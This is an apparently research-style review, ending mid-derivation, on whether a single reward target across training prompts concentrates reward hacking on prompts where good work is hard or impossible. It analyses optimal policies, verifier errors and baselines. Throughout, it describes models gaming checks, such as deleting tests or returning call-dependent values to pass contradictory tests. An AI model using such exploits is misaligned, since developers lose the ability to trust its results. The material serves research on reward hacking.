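# Uniform reward targets and exploitation on inputs with low attainable quality

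## Attainable quality, proxy rewards and what a uniform target is

In the reinforcement learning stage of training, a language model writes responses, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write responses like the ones that scored well. The score usually stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether a program really works or whether a reader would find an answer useful. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without doing the work that the score stands for. Developers train on thousands of prompts at once, usually with one scoring rule, although good work is much easier to produce on some prompts than on others. It is an open question whether using the same rule for every prompt concentrates reward hacking on the prompts where little good work is possible.

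Suppose two coding tasks each ask for a short function and come with a file of tests. A response earns 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. On the first task, the model writes a correct function nine times in ten. On the second, one test expects the function to return 4 for an input of 2, and another expects 5 for the same input. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) build tasks like the second one in *ImpossibleBench* by copying a test and changing the expected value. No ordinary function can pass both tests. A response can still earn 1 if it deletes one of the tests, or if its function counts how often it has run and returns 4 the first time and 5 the next. A response that follows the instructions and points out the contradiction earns 0.

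Similar flaws also arise by accident. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 731 tasks from real software projects and classified 15 as having instructions that contradict the tests.

### The training loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes training on checkable problems as a cycle of sampling several answers to several questions, adjusting the model toward the correct ones, and repeating on the same data. The model receives a prompt and writes a group of responses, perhaps eight or sixteen, which differ because text generation is partly random. A scorer assigns each response a number. An update then changes the model's parameters slightly, making responses with relatively high scores more likely and those with low scores less likely. The updated model generates the next group.

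The model therefore produces its own training examples, and training can directly reinforce a trick only if it appears in a sample. If a trick appears once and scores 1 while the other seven attempts score 0, the update favours it over all of them.

Many training runs also include a KL penalty, which grows as the model's distribution of responses moves away from the one it started with. The larger the penalty's coefficient, beta, the closer the model stays to its starting point and the less room it has to pursue reward. With the penalty, the best possible policy has an exact formula, discussed with the theory of the optimum. Lambert notes that many recipes for reasoning models drop the penalty, partly because developers considered their reward functions less prone to over-optimization.

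The scorer comes in two main kinds. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a separate model, called the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Its predictions serve as the score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier accepts or rejects each response. The verifier may be a test suite, a program that compares a final answer with an answer key, or sometimes another language model.

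### Proxy reward, true quality and exploits

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) describes both settings in the same terms. Training maximizes a proxy reward, but the designers care about a ground truth reward, or "true quality", that they cannot write down exactly. The gap between the two is obvious for a reward model, which has learned from a limited set of human judgments, but verifiers have one too. A mathematics checker typically checks only the final answer, not the steps, and unit tests cover only some of the inputs that a program will receive.

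A verifier produces a false positive when it accepts a wrong response and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, separates random errors from systematic ones, which depend on a property of the response such as its format or a keyword. Training can amplify only systematic false positives, because the model can learn to produce the property that triggers them. An exploit is a response, or a way of producing one, that earns proxy reward without the corresponding true quality.

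Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) formalize this for each prompt in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. For a prompt x, the pass rate p(x) is the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and the hack share q(x) is the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong. Exploits then make up p(x)·q(x) of all responses, and accepted correct responses make up p(x)·(1 − q(x)). Training maximizes the average of p(x) over prompts, and q(x) does not appear in that objective. If the model passes the first coding task 90% of the time with correct functions, and the contradictory one 90% of the time by deleting a test, the two tasks contribute equally to the reward.

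### Why attainable quality differs between prompts

The attainable ceiling of a prompt is the highest expected true quality the model can reach on it within its training budget. It depends on the model and the budget as well as the prompt, and it can be low for three different reasons.

Some inputs have no good response, so more training cannot raise the quality attainable on them. *Truthgate* (2026) calls a coding task impossible if no solution consistent with its specification passes its visible tests. Questions that rest on a false premise or leave out a fact needed for the answer are similar.

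In other cases a good response exists but the model almost never produces it. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, call a problem hard for a model if even a large number of independent attempts almost never contains a success. Such problems are common in ordinary training data. When they ran a model with 4 billion parameters on a standard set of mathematics problems, fewer than half yielded a correct answer in 32 attempts. However, the starting pass rate is not a reliable measure of the best quality a model can attain. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes hard prompts that yield only wrong answers for many training steps and then become solvable fairly abruptly. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that the starting model failed in all 256 samples. A later version of the model could solve some of them, and it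 then lost some of those again. The definition mentions a budget because what a model can solve changes during training.

Attainable quality can also be low because the allowed effort is too small. A model that needs 20,000 tokens (the word fragments in which it writes) to work through a proof will fail if the developer cuts it off at 8,000. Qu and colleagues warn that short limits can make easy problems look hard, and they allowed up to 32,000 tokens per response before judging difficulty. They also found that training on such problems often goes well, since the model learns to compress its reasoning. This kind of limit on quality can ease during training, or immediately if the developer allows more tokens.

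In the contradictory coding task, attainable quality depends on what the designers want. If they want a function that honestly passes every test, attainable quality is zero. If a clear report of the contradiction would satisfy them, attainable quality is high, and the fault lies in a scoring rule that gives such a report no reward. The difference matters to anyone repairing the task, but it matters much less for the update, because honest work gets a reward of 0 and an exploit gets 1 in both cases.

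False negatives produce the same pattern of rewards on a larger scale. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks from real software projects. They found a test that rejects correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that their model never solved in eight attempts, and in 20% of the tasks that it solved in some attempts but not all. So a pass rate of zero may mean that the task is impossible, that it is too hard for the model, or that the verifier is wrong. An experiment that sorts prompts by pass rate alone mixes these cases together.

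Responses to a prompt can vary little in quality even when the ceiling is high. If a prompt asks for the capital of France, nearly every response is right, so the ceiling is high and there is almost no variation. A difficult proof that the model completes once in five attempts has a lower ceiling and far more variation. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define reward variance for each prompt and model as the average squared distance of a response's reward from the mean reward on that prompt. They prove that learning is slow when this variance is low across the training prompts. Their definition measures variation in the proxy reward, and true quality can vary by a different amount. If ten answers are equally good but a reward model scores the longer ones higher, training can act only on the reward model's errors. This kind of exploitation can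 occur even when the ceiling is high, so an experiment that confuses a low ceiling with low variation in true quality could attribute an effect of the low variation to the ceiling.

### Four things "uniform target" can mean

In the loosest sense, a target is uniform when training maximizes the same reward function on every prompt. Shang and colleagues write the usual objective as the expected proxy reward, averaged over prompts and over the model's responses. This objective does not adjust for the quality attainable on each prompt, so an extra tenth of a point counts the same on a prompt that allows no good response as on an easy one. It favors more reward on every prompt, without limit, but does not require all prompts to reach the same score.

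A fixed pass mark is stricter. In SWE-Gym, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, a proposed fix receives a reward of 1 if it passes all the hidden tests and 0 otherwise, so a fix that repairs most of a difficult bug scores the same as an empty one. This may do no harm when the model can reach the mark legitimately. But when it can't, the only responses that receive any reward are false positives, which pass the tests without correctly fixing the bug.

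*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested a fixed saturation point by cutting every score above 5.0 down to 5.0, whatever the prompt. Suppose that the best honest responses score 7 on one prompt and 2 on another. The cap removes the incentive to improve honest responses to the first prompt beyond 5, while only exploits can raise the score on the second from 2 to 5. The paper also tested subtracting a reference reward, which is the score of a reference response to the same prompt, and passing the difference through a curve that flattens out, so that the saturation point varies with the prompt.

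Equal optimization pressure concerns the size of the updates. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm now standard in RLVR, compares each response with the others in its group and then, in the form that Gupta and Joshi give, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a reward model's scores range from 0 to 1 on one prompt and from 0.50 to 0.52 on another, both groups produce updates of about the same size after the division, although the second group's differences may be little more than noise. A group whose scores are all identical still produces no update. One variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division.

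A single training run can be uniform in several of these ways at once. GRPO on all-or-nothing coding tasks combines the same reward, the same pass mark and, if it keeps the division by the standard deviation of rewards, equal pressure. Developers also depart from uniformity before training begins. Lambert reports that many keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, because the update has nothing to compare when every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. That filter removes many prompts with low ceilings, but it keeps a prompt whose only passes are exploits if the pass rate falls within that range.

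### The hypothesis

Let c(x), the ceiling of prompt x, be the highest attainable probability of a correct response. Accepted correct responses can then make up at most c(x) of all responses to that prompt. If training brings the pass rate to the same level t on every prompt, exploits must make up at least t − c(x) of the responses. With t at 0.9, no exploits are needed on a prompt with a ceiling of 0.9, but they must make up at least 60% of responses on a prompt with a ceiling of 0.3, and at least 90% on the contradictory task, which has a ceiling of 0.

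A uniform objective does not guarantee uniform results. The model may stay at a pass rate of 0.3 on the middle prompt and at zero on the impossible one, which leaves the average reward lower. Whether training closes this gap through exploits depends on which responses the model happens to sample, how easily the verifier can be fooled, and how the algorithm computes its updates.

The hypothesis has two testable parts. The first is that when training applies one target to all inputs, and the proxy has errors that the model can learn to trigger, exploits become a larger fraction of responses on inputs with a low ceiling than on inputs with a high one. The second is that fitting the target to each input's ceiling makes that difference smaller.

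The first part of the claim is false if exploitation is no more common on inputs with low attainable quality. It is also much weaker if the difference disappears among inputs with equally weak verifiers, because worse tests on hard tasks could then explain the difference. The second part is false if input-specific targets leave exploitation unchanged. The claim could well be true for a fixed pass mark and false for equal pressure, so a result about one kind of uniformity does not show whether the claim holds for the others.

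The fraction of all responses that are exploits is safer to compare across prompts than the hack share, which is the fraction of passing responses that are exploits. The hack share rises as honest success falls, even when the rate of exploitation stays the same. Suppose that 5% of responses are exploits on every prompt. The hack share is about 6% on a prompt where another 80% of responses are correct, and 50% where only another 5% are correct. On an impossible task, it is 100% if any response passes.

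Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the hypothesis. Theory of the optimum can show which responses an objective favours once it is fully optimized, under assumptions that real runs meet only roughly. Theory of baselines (the values that algorithms subtract from rewards before an update) and of normalization can show which way an algorithm pushes the model on a hard input during training. In small simulations, the experimenter knows the true quality of every response and can change the highest attainable quality while holding the verifier fixed. This isolates a cause, but in a system far simpler than a language model. Fine-tuning experiments test whether the effect also appears in real models. Those that change the target itself give the most direct evidence on the second part of the hypothesis, but researchers must estimate true quality and can seldom do many runs. Measurements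 of finished models cover the strongest systems and the most realistic tasks. They can show that cheating rises with difficulty, but not that a uniform training target caused the rise, since outsiders rarely know what targets the developer used.

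## What theory predicts when training reaches its optimum

If we ignore the approximations of a real training run, we can work out which policy (distribution of responses to each prompt) scores best on the training objective. Without a KL penalty, any policy that puts all its probability on top-scoring responses is optimal, whether those responses are honest work or exploits, so the result is not very informative. With the penalty, there is a single optimal policy, which can be written as a formula.

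Write π₀(y|x) for the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x, and r(x, y) for the proxy reward. Training maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new policy's responses. If the model can adjust its responses to each prompt independently, the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, rewrite the objective on one prompt as β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*.

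Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, describe this policy as an exponential tilt of the starting one. At β = 0.5, training multiplies a response's probability relative to another's by about 7.4 for each extra point of reward it earns. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, point out that reward and β affect the policy only through their ratio. Doubling every reward on a prompt therefore has the same effect as halving β for that prompt.

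### Scores on different prompts have no common zero

If a reward model adds 3 points to every response to one prompt, the factor exp(3/β) appears in both the numerator for each response and Z(x), so it cancels and the best policy stays the same. Rewards affect the best policy only through differences between responses to the same prompt, so the fact that all responses to a prompt score badly does not by itself add pressure.

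This is fortunate because human comparisons don't determine the overall level of a reward model's scores. Reward models trained on comparisons commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Adding a constant C(x) to both scores leaves the difference unchanged, so, as Wang and colleagues explain, the comparison data don't determine C(x), which may differ for every prompt. Typical scores of 4 for poems and 1 for proofs are therefore not evidence that the poems are better.

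The undetermined constant C(x) does not affect plain maximization, but it does affect a threshold shared across prompts. The effect of any non-linear transformation of the scores depends on C(x), including the cap at 5.0 that Fu and colleagues tested. That cap could erase the differences between all the good responses to one prompt and leave those for another prompt unchanged, even if the two prompts allow equally good responses. A pass mark on raw reward-model scores has the same problem. Test-suite scores do not, because 0 means fail and 1 means pass on every prompt.

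### Rewards of 0 or 1

With a verifier, the formula multiplies the weight of every accepted response by the same factor, exp(1/β), which is 100 when β is about 0.22. Suppose the starting model uses an exploit with probability 0.01 on each of three prompts, which differ only in how often it succeeds honestly. On the easiest prompt, it succeeds honestly with probability 0.30. After the multiplication, honest success has a weight of 30, the exploit has a weight of 1, and rejected responses keep their weight of 0.69. Dividing each weight by the total, 31.69, gives the new probabilities.

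| Honest success at the start | Honest success at the optimum | Exploits at the optimum | Rejected responses at the optimum | Hack share, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 95% | 3% | 2% | 1/31 |
| 0.001 | 5% | 48% | 47% | 10/11 |
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 1 |

Before training, the exploit is equally common on all three prompts. At the optimum, it appears in 3% of responses to the easiest prompt and about half of responses to the other two. Its weight is 1 on every prompt, so its share depends on the weight of the other responses. On the easy prompt, honest answers have thirty times the exploit's weight and gain nearly all the probability that failures lose. On the impossible prompt, the only other responses are failures.

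The penalty limits how far training can go, so the formula also gives the highest honest success rate possible on each prompt. Without an exploit, that rate would be 98% on the easiest prompt, 9% on the middle one and zero on the impossible one. The exploit therefore also lowers honest success on the middle prompt, from 9% to 5%.

Exploitation as a fraction of all responses follows the hypothesis closely here, but the hack share does not change. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) states this as a general result and credits it to earlier work. If a verifier never rejects a correct response, the hack share on each prompt is the same at the optimum as in the starting model, for every positive β. The paper describes training as a filter that changes the total probability of the accepted responses but not their relative probabilities. Real training can depart from this, partly because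 all prompts share the same model parameters.

The filter result also implies a limit on how often the model produces exploits, however hard the developer optimizes. As β shrinks toward zero, the model stops giving rejected responses, and the fraction of its responses that are exploits approaches the starting hack share. This limit is 1 response in 31 on the easy prompt, 10 in 11 on the middle prompt, and every response on the impossible one. A model that never produces an exploit at the start will not produce one at the optimum either, because multiplying a starting probability of zero by 100 still gives zero.

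Li and colleagues warn that pooled hack shares can mislead. Many studies report exploits as a share of all accepted responses across prompts. Training raises the pass rate by a larger factor on hard prompts, where the hack share is high, so the pooled share rises under pure filtering. It rose by 0.057 in their environment. In the three-prompt example, it rises from 9% to 50%, although the hack share on each prompt is unchanged. An experimenter who saw only the pooled share could easily conclude that training had taught the model to prefer exploits to honest work.

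Some training objectives are designed to put more pressure on hard prompts, such as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Matrenok and colleagues prove that its optimum is the ordinary formula with β replaced by β/(k(1 − p*)^(k−1)), where p* is the pass rate at the optimum. A high pass rate strengthens the penalty, so training focuses less on prompts the model already handles well and relatively more on those it rarely solves. But this applies to any response the verifier accepts, including exploits. With k = 2 and the numbers above, the pass rate on the easy prompt falls from 98% to 78%, and exploits fall from 3.2% to 2.5% of responses. On the impossible prompt, exploits stay at about 50%, so adjusting the pressure to each prompt in this way increases the relative difference in exploitation.

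### Rewards that add error to quality

Reward models give graded scores, and an error can raise the score of any response, good or bad. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a simple model of this situation. It rests on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Let the proxy reward be true quality plus an independent error, and let both follow normal distributions. If a response's proxy score is a distance d above the average, its expected quality is above average by

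d · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

The rest of d is error. This is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting on the proxy selects partly for quality and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances.

Gao and colleagues study averages over many prompts, but the same identity applies to each prompt separately. Suppose the error has a standard deviation (SD) of 0.5 on both an easy and a hard prompt, and quality has an SD of 1 on the easy prompt and 0.25 on the hard one, where the model's best responses are only slightly better than its typical ones.

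Under plain maximization with a KL penalty, the exponential tilt raises the average of each normal component by its variance divided by β. Quality therefore rises by 1/β on the easy prompt and 0.0625/β on the hard one, while error rises by 0.25/β on both. As a result, error makes up 80% of the gain in reward on the hard prompt, compared with 20% on the easy one.

A pass mark changes the amounts of quality and error. Suppose the mark is 2 points above each prompt's own average. A response that only just reaches it has, on average, 1.6 points of extra quality and 0.4 of error on the easy prompt, but 0.4 of quality and 1.6 of error on the hard one. About 1 in 27 of the starting model's responses reaches the mark on the easy prompt, compared with about 1 in 5,800 on the hard one. To lift the average response to the mark by tilting, a developer would need a β of 0.625 on the easy prompt and 0.156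 on the hard one, which is four times the pressure. The hard prompt does even worse if the mark is the same absolute score everywhere and the hard prompt's average is a point lower. Its responses must then score 3 points above their average, and 2.4 of those points are error.

Dividing rewards by each prompt's SD, as group normalization does, falls between these cases. The proxy's SD is about 1.12 on the easy prompt and 0.56 on the hard one, so the division doubles both the pressure and the error absorbed on the hard prompt relative to the easy one. The pressure is still uniform in the sense that the KL divergence between the old and new policies becomes 1/(2β²) on both prompts.

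| Objective | Easy prompt: gain in quality, gain in error | Hard prompt: gain in quality, gain in error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain maximization, β = 0.5 | 2.0, 0.5 | 0.125, 0.5 |
| Rewards divided by each prompt's SD, β = 0.5 | 1.8, 0.45 | 0.22, 0.89 |
| Pass mark 2 above each prompt's average | 1.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 1.6 |

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) identifies the same weakness in normalization. The variance of a group's rewards mixes real differences in quality with measurement error. In the example, error accounts for 20% of that variance on the easy prompt and 80% on the hard one, but the division does not adjust for this. The paper proposes giving less weight to responses whose scores are uncertain.

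### Which kinds of uniformity the hypothesis fits

The hypothesis fits a common pass mark best. Exploitation differed about sixteenfold in the 0-or-1 example, and in the normal example a common distance to the mark quadrupled the error absorbed on the hard prompt. The hypothesis also fits equal optimization pressure, but less strongly, since the difference there was a factor of two.

A common saturation point, such as the cap at 5.0, fits the theory only if hard prompts score lower than easy ones. That condition can fail with a Bradley–Terry reward model, which leaves an additive constant undetermined for each prompt. This is one reason to measure scores relative to a reference reward for each prompt.

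Maximizing the same graded reward on every prompt fits the hypothesis only in a weak sense. The gain on the hard prompt consists mostly of error, but the amount of error is no larger than on the easy prompt. The 0-or-1 example gave a different result because a response that passes can earn nothing more. Honest work and exploits therefore compete for the same probability, and exploits become rare when honest work is plentiful. With a graded reward that has no maximum, a response can gain from both quality and error, so good work does not displace exploits.

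The two examples also differ in what makes a prompt vulnerable. With a verifier, vulnerability depends on how likely honest success is compared with exploits, which is close to what the hypothesis means by a ceiling. With a graded reward, it depends on how much quality varies among the model's responses. Under this theory, the request for the capital of France behaves like the hard prompt, despite its high ceiling.

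Fitting the target to the prompt limits how much error training rewards, but it doesn't change error's share of the score above average. Lowering the hard prompt's pass mark from 2 points above average to 0.5 reduces the error in a barely passing response from 1.6 to 0.4, the same as on the easy prompt. The gain in quality also shrinks, from 0.4 to 0.1, so error still makes up 80% of the total. Only a better proxy or more good responses to choose from can change that share.

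### Whether proxies are worse on hard prompts

Both examples assume that the proxy is equally flawed on easy and hard prompts. If it is worse on hard ones, all the predictions become stronger. Raising the SD of the error on the hard prompt from 0.5 to 1 quadruples the error that plain maximization exploits there. Maximizing the same reward everywhere would then also fit the hypothesis in the amount of error exploited, but the cause would be a worse proxy, not lower attainable quality.

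For reward models, the evidence is suggestive. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) holds that people comparing responses disagree more when prompts are complex or ambiguous. It estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of human comparisons, are noisy. That figure covers the whole collection, so it does not show how much noisier the labels are on hard prompts.

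Model-based verifiers are better studied, and the result is less simple. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers without seeing the correct ones. They sorted several thousand problems into four groups by how often the models solved them. The judges recognized fewer of the correct answers on harder problems, but their ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. Gupta and Joshi report that one such verifier rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

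*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) reports similar results for models that check their own work on three mathematics benchmarks of increasing difficulty. An 8-billion-parameter model accepted 34% of its wrong solutions on MATH500, 24% on AMC 2023 and none on AIME 2024. A 70-billion-parameter model accepted 87%, 84% and 83%. There were fewer than thirty wrong solutions per model on the two harder benchmarks, too few to establish a decline, but these results don't suggest that models accept wrong solutions more often as problems get harder.

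Difficulty thus seems to make these verifiers reject more correct responses without making them accept more incorrect ones. Those rejections still increase exploitation at the optimum. Suppose honest success starts with probability 0.02 and the exploit with probability 0.01, and both have the same multiplier of 100. Exploits then make up 25% of responses. If the verifier rejects half of the correct responses, that share rises to 34%, because fewer correct responses receive the multiplier.

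*HARDTESTGEN* (2025) compares test suites for programming problems by their precision, the share of passing programs that are correct. On difficult problems, with programs from a model of 7 billion parameters, the existing TACO tests had a precision of 18% and the paper's own, larger suite had 56%, so the hack shares were 82% and 44%. These shares are high partly because a weak model writes few correct programs for hard problems. But both suites were run on the same programs, so the difference between them comes from the tests. The larger suite's advantage also grew with difficulty, which suggests that the weaknesses of ordinary tests matter most on hard problems. If training acts as a filter, it will preserve whatever hack share the tests allow at the start.

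### Errors with heavy tails

If error is normal and independent of quality, then higher proxy scores always mean higher expected quality, so optimization can be wasteful but never harmful. Experiments contradict this prediction. Gao and colleagues tested it using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, and treated its output as the "gold" score. They trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preference labels. They then optimized against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without any training.

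The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and a and b are fitted constants. The formula was fitted on up to 1,000 samples per prompt and still held at 60,000. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, and worked much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which strong optimization produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, and its scores for them no longer track quality.

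They also compared a 6-billion-parameter policy with a 1.2-billion-parameter one. The larger policy started from better responses and gained less gold score from optimization, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. This fits the prediction that plain maximization exploits as much proxy error where there is little quality to gain as where there is a lot. The support is indirect because the comparison is between models and all the curves are averages over prompts.

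Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy. A heavy tail means that the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. The construction raises the probability of scoring above a very high threshold t to about c/t. Those rare responses add at least c to the average reward, and the KL divergence shrinks toward zero as t grows. If the extreme scores come from error in the proxy, quality is no better than at the start.

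They prove a similar result for pass marks. If error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of responses above the mark falls back to the starting average as the mark rises. If error is independent of quality but has a light enough tail, and quality has no upper limit, that average grows without bound.

A simple stand-in for a heavy-tailed error is one that is zero in 999 responses out of 1,000 and 5 points in the remaining one, with quality distributed as before. At a pass mark 2 points above average, responses with the large error make up about 4% of passing responses on the easy prompt and practically all of them on the hard one. At a mark 4 points above average, they make up 96% on the easy prompt too. Heavy tails therefore fit the hypothesis at moderate marks, but at extreme marks the difference between prompts disappears because exploitation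 is nearly complete on all of them.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked normally distributed. They scored random strings of tokens and 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. Even the best input they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would add far more KL divergence than its reward could justify. They observe that light tails and independence together should prevent the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, and suspect that the independence assumption fails.

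The assumption that error is independent of quality matters. In one of their examples, quality is normal with an SD of 1, and error has an SD of 2 for responses within one point of average quality and is zero for all others. Although the error is unbiased and light-tailed, nearly all extreme scores go to responses in that middle range, so a very high pass mark selects responses of roughly average quality.

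*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this to best-of-n selection when quality has an upper limit. With independent normal errors, selection from enough responses finds the best quality available. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exactly exponential, quality levels off below the maximum, and with heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the starting average. But if errors are normal and their spread depends on quality, selection converges on the quality level where the spread is largest. When that level is low, best-of-n does worse than picking a response at random. This case most resembles reward hacking, because a program that deletes its own tests has poor quality and a very large error.

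Measurements on real reward models suggest that such failures are uncommon and depend on the task. Gui and colleagues tested whether the top-scoring eighth of responses was correct less often than the average response, using 13 reward models and five tasks. This happened in 6 of the 65 combinations, all on MBPP+, a set of short Python problems. For one of those models, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct one 17 percentage points less often than choosing at random. None of the 13 models failed this way on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so difficulty alone does not seem to cause the failure.

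Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, drew 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts and estimated the shape of the upper end of the reward-model scores for each prompt. The shape varied widely, and they conclude that no fixed selection strategy suits every prompt. Their method adjusts how cautiously it selects for each prompt, and it achieved higher true reward than fixed strategies in most of their comparisons. However, they use "heavy tail" to mean a concentration of responses near the maximum score, which is not how Kwa and colleagues use the term. They also measured the scores and not the errors in them, and Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the top scores was a poor predictor of where selection would do harm. The measure that Gui and colleagues propose does use true correctness, but it averages over all the prompts in a task, both easy and hard.

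## What baselines and reward normalization do to hard inputs

The optimal-policy formula describes the policy that training would reach if it ran to completion. Real runs stop earlier, so what a model has learned depends on the direction and size of its updates. Most algorithms compute an update from each response's advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline, sometimes divided by a measure of spread. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

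The baseline is usually an estimate of the average reward on the same prompt, so the algorithm compares each response with what the model normally achieves there instead of with a common standard. But a baseline cannot lower the target for hard prompts, as a short derivation shows.

### Why a baseline leaves the target unchanged

Training raises the expected reward by moving the model's parameters along its gradient. On a prompt x, the gradient is

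E[ r(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x) ],

where the average runs over the model's own responses y, and ∇log π(y|x) is the direction that makes y more likely. Subtracting a baseline b(x), the same for every response, changes the gradient by −b(x) times

E[ ∇log π(y|x) ] = Σ π(y|x) · ∇log π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all responses to an input sum to 1, so no update can make every response more likely, and adding the same amount to every reward does not change the average update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) uses this identity to show which parts of several popular algorithms affect the objective and which affect only the noise.

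A baseline is meant to reduce the noise in updates. If the gradients of different responses have about the same length, that noise depends mainly on the mean squared advantage. With rewards of 0 or 1 and a pass rate of p, the mean squared advantage is p without a baseline and p(1 − p) with a baseline of p. The baseline therefore cuts it from 0.9 to 0.09 on a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9, but only from 0.05 to 0.0475 on a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05.

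Suppose that honest attempts at a prompt succeed at most 30% of the time. Once the model reaches that rate, the baseline is 0.3, and an exploit that passes still has an advantage of 0.7. The baseline follows the model's performance, but it doesn't make 0.3 the target. To lower the target for a prompt, developers have to change the reward function, for example by flattening it above a prompt-specific reference, as some later experiments do.

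### Four ways to estimate the baseline

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second network, the value function, to predict the reward from the prompt and the text written so far. This prediction is the baseline, so the baseline can change in the middle of a response. If the network has learned that editing the test file leads to a pass, its prediction jumps at the edit, and the tokens that begin the edit receive most of the credit.

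RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) needs no second network. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response with the average reward of the others. GRPO uses the average of the whole group, including the response itself. Bay and Yearick prove that including it multiplies every RLOO advantage by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. The factor is 15/16 in a group of 16 and is the same for every prompt, so a slightly higher learning rate cancels it.

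An algorithm can also subtract the average reward of the whole batch, which covers many prompts. The table compares the four baselines on a hard prompt where 1 of 16 responses passes and the batch average is 0.6.

| Baseline | Advantage of the accepted response | Advantage of each rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| PPO's value function, if it predicts 1/16 | +0.94 | −0.06 |
| RLOO | +1.00 | −0.07 |
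| GRPO's group mean, before any division | +0.94 | −0.06 |
| Batch-wide mean | +0.40 | −0.60 |

The batch-wide mean hardly depends on any single response, so it too leaves the expected gradient almost unchanged. But it removes little noise on prompts far from the average. If all 16 attempts at a hard prompt fail, each gets an advantage of −0.6, and the update makes those responses less likely. These updates cancel over many groups, but the update from a single group can shift probability toward responses outside the sample, including exploits. The overall effect, which can be studied directly in small simulations, also depends on what the model learns from its other prompts.

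In *Part I*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared group and batch normalization, which both subtract the mean reward and divide by the standard deviation. They trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with rewards of 0 or 1. Group normalization gave steadier training and higher accuracy, while batch normalization sometimes collapsed. Batch normalization recovered when they changed the rewards to −1 and 1. This is puzzling because the normalized advantages are the same with either pair of rewards. The recovery may be due more to implementation details or variation between runs.

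The developers of REINFORCE++, an algorithm that uses batch normalization, argue for this normalization because optimizing too hard within a single prompt, in their view, can lead to reward hacking, especially when the responses are similar. Liu and colleagues report this argument, but their comparison measured accuracy and did not test it.

### Which exploits gain probability

Suppose a task gives partial credit and a program can earn 0.5 by printing memorized answers to half the tests. This exploit has an advantage of −0.4 on a prompt where the model's expected reward is 0.9, so training suppresses it. The same exploit has an advantage of +0.45 on a prompt where the expected reward is 0.05, so training reinforces it.

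This is consistent with the proof that baselines have no effect on average. Without a baseline, the exploit would receive a push of +0.5 on both prompts. But on the easy prompt, most other responses would receive a stronger push, and because the probabilities sum to 1, the exploit would lose probability to them. With a baseline, the same competition shows up in the sign of a single response's advantage.

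Shang and colleagues work out which outputs attract probability in a simplified model with one prompt and exact gradients. In the simplest case, each output y has its own logit, a number that the softmax function converts into a probability. Training changes the logit at a rate of

π(y) · (r(y) − V),

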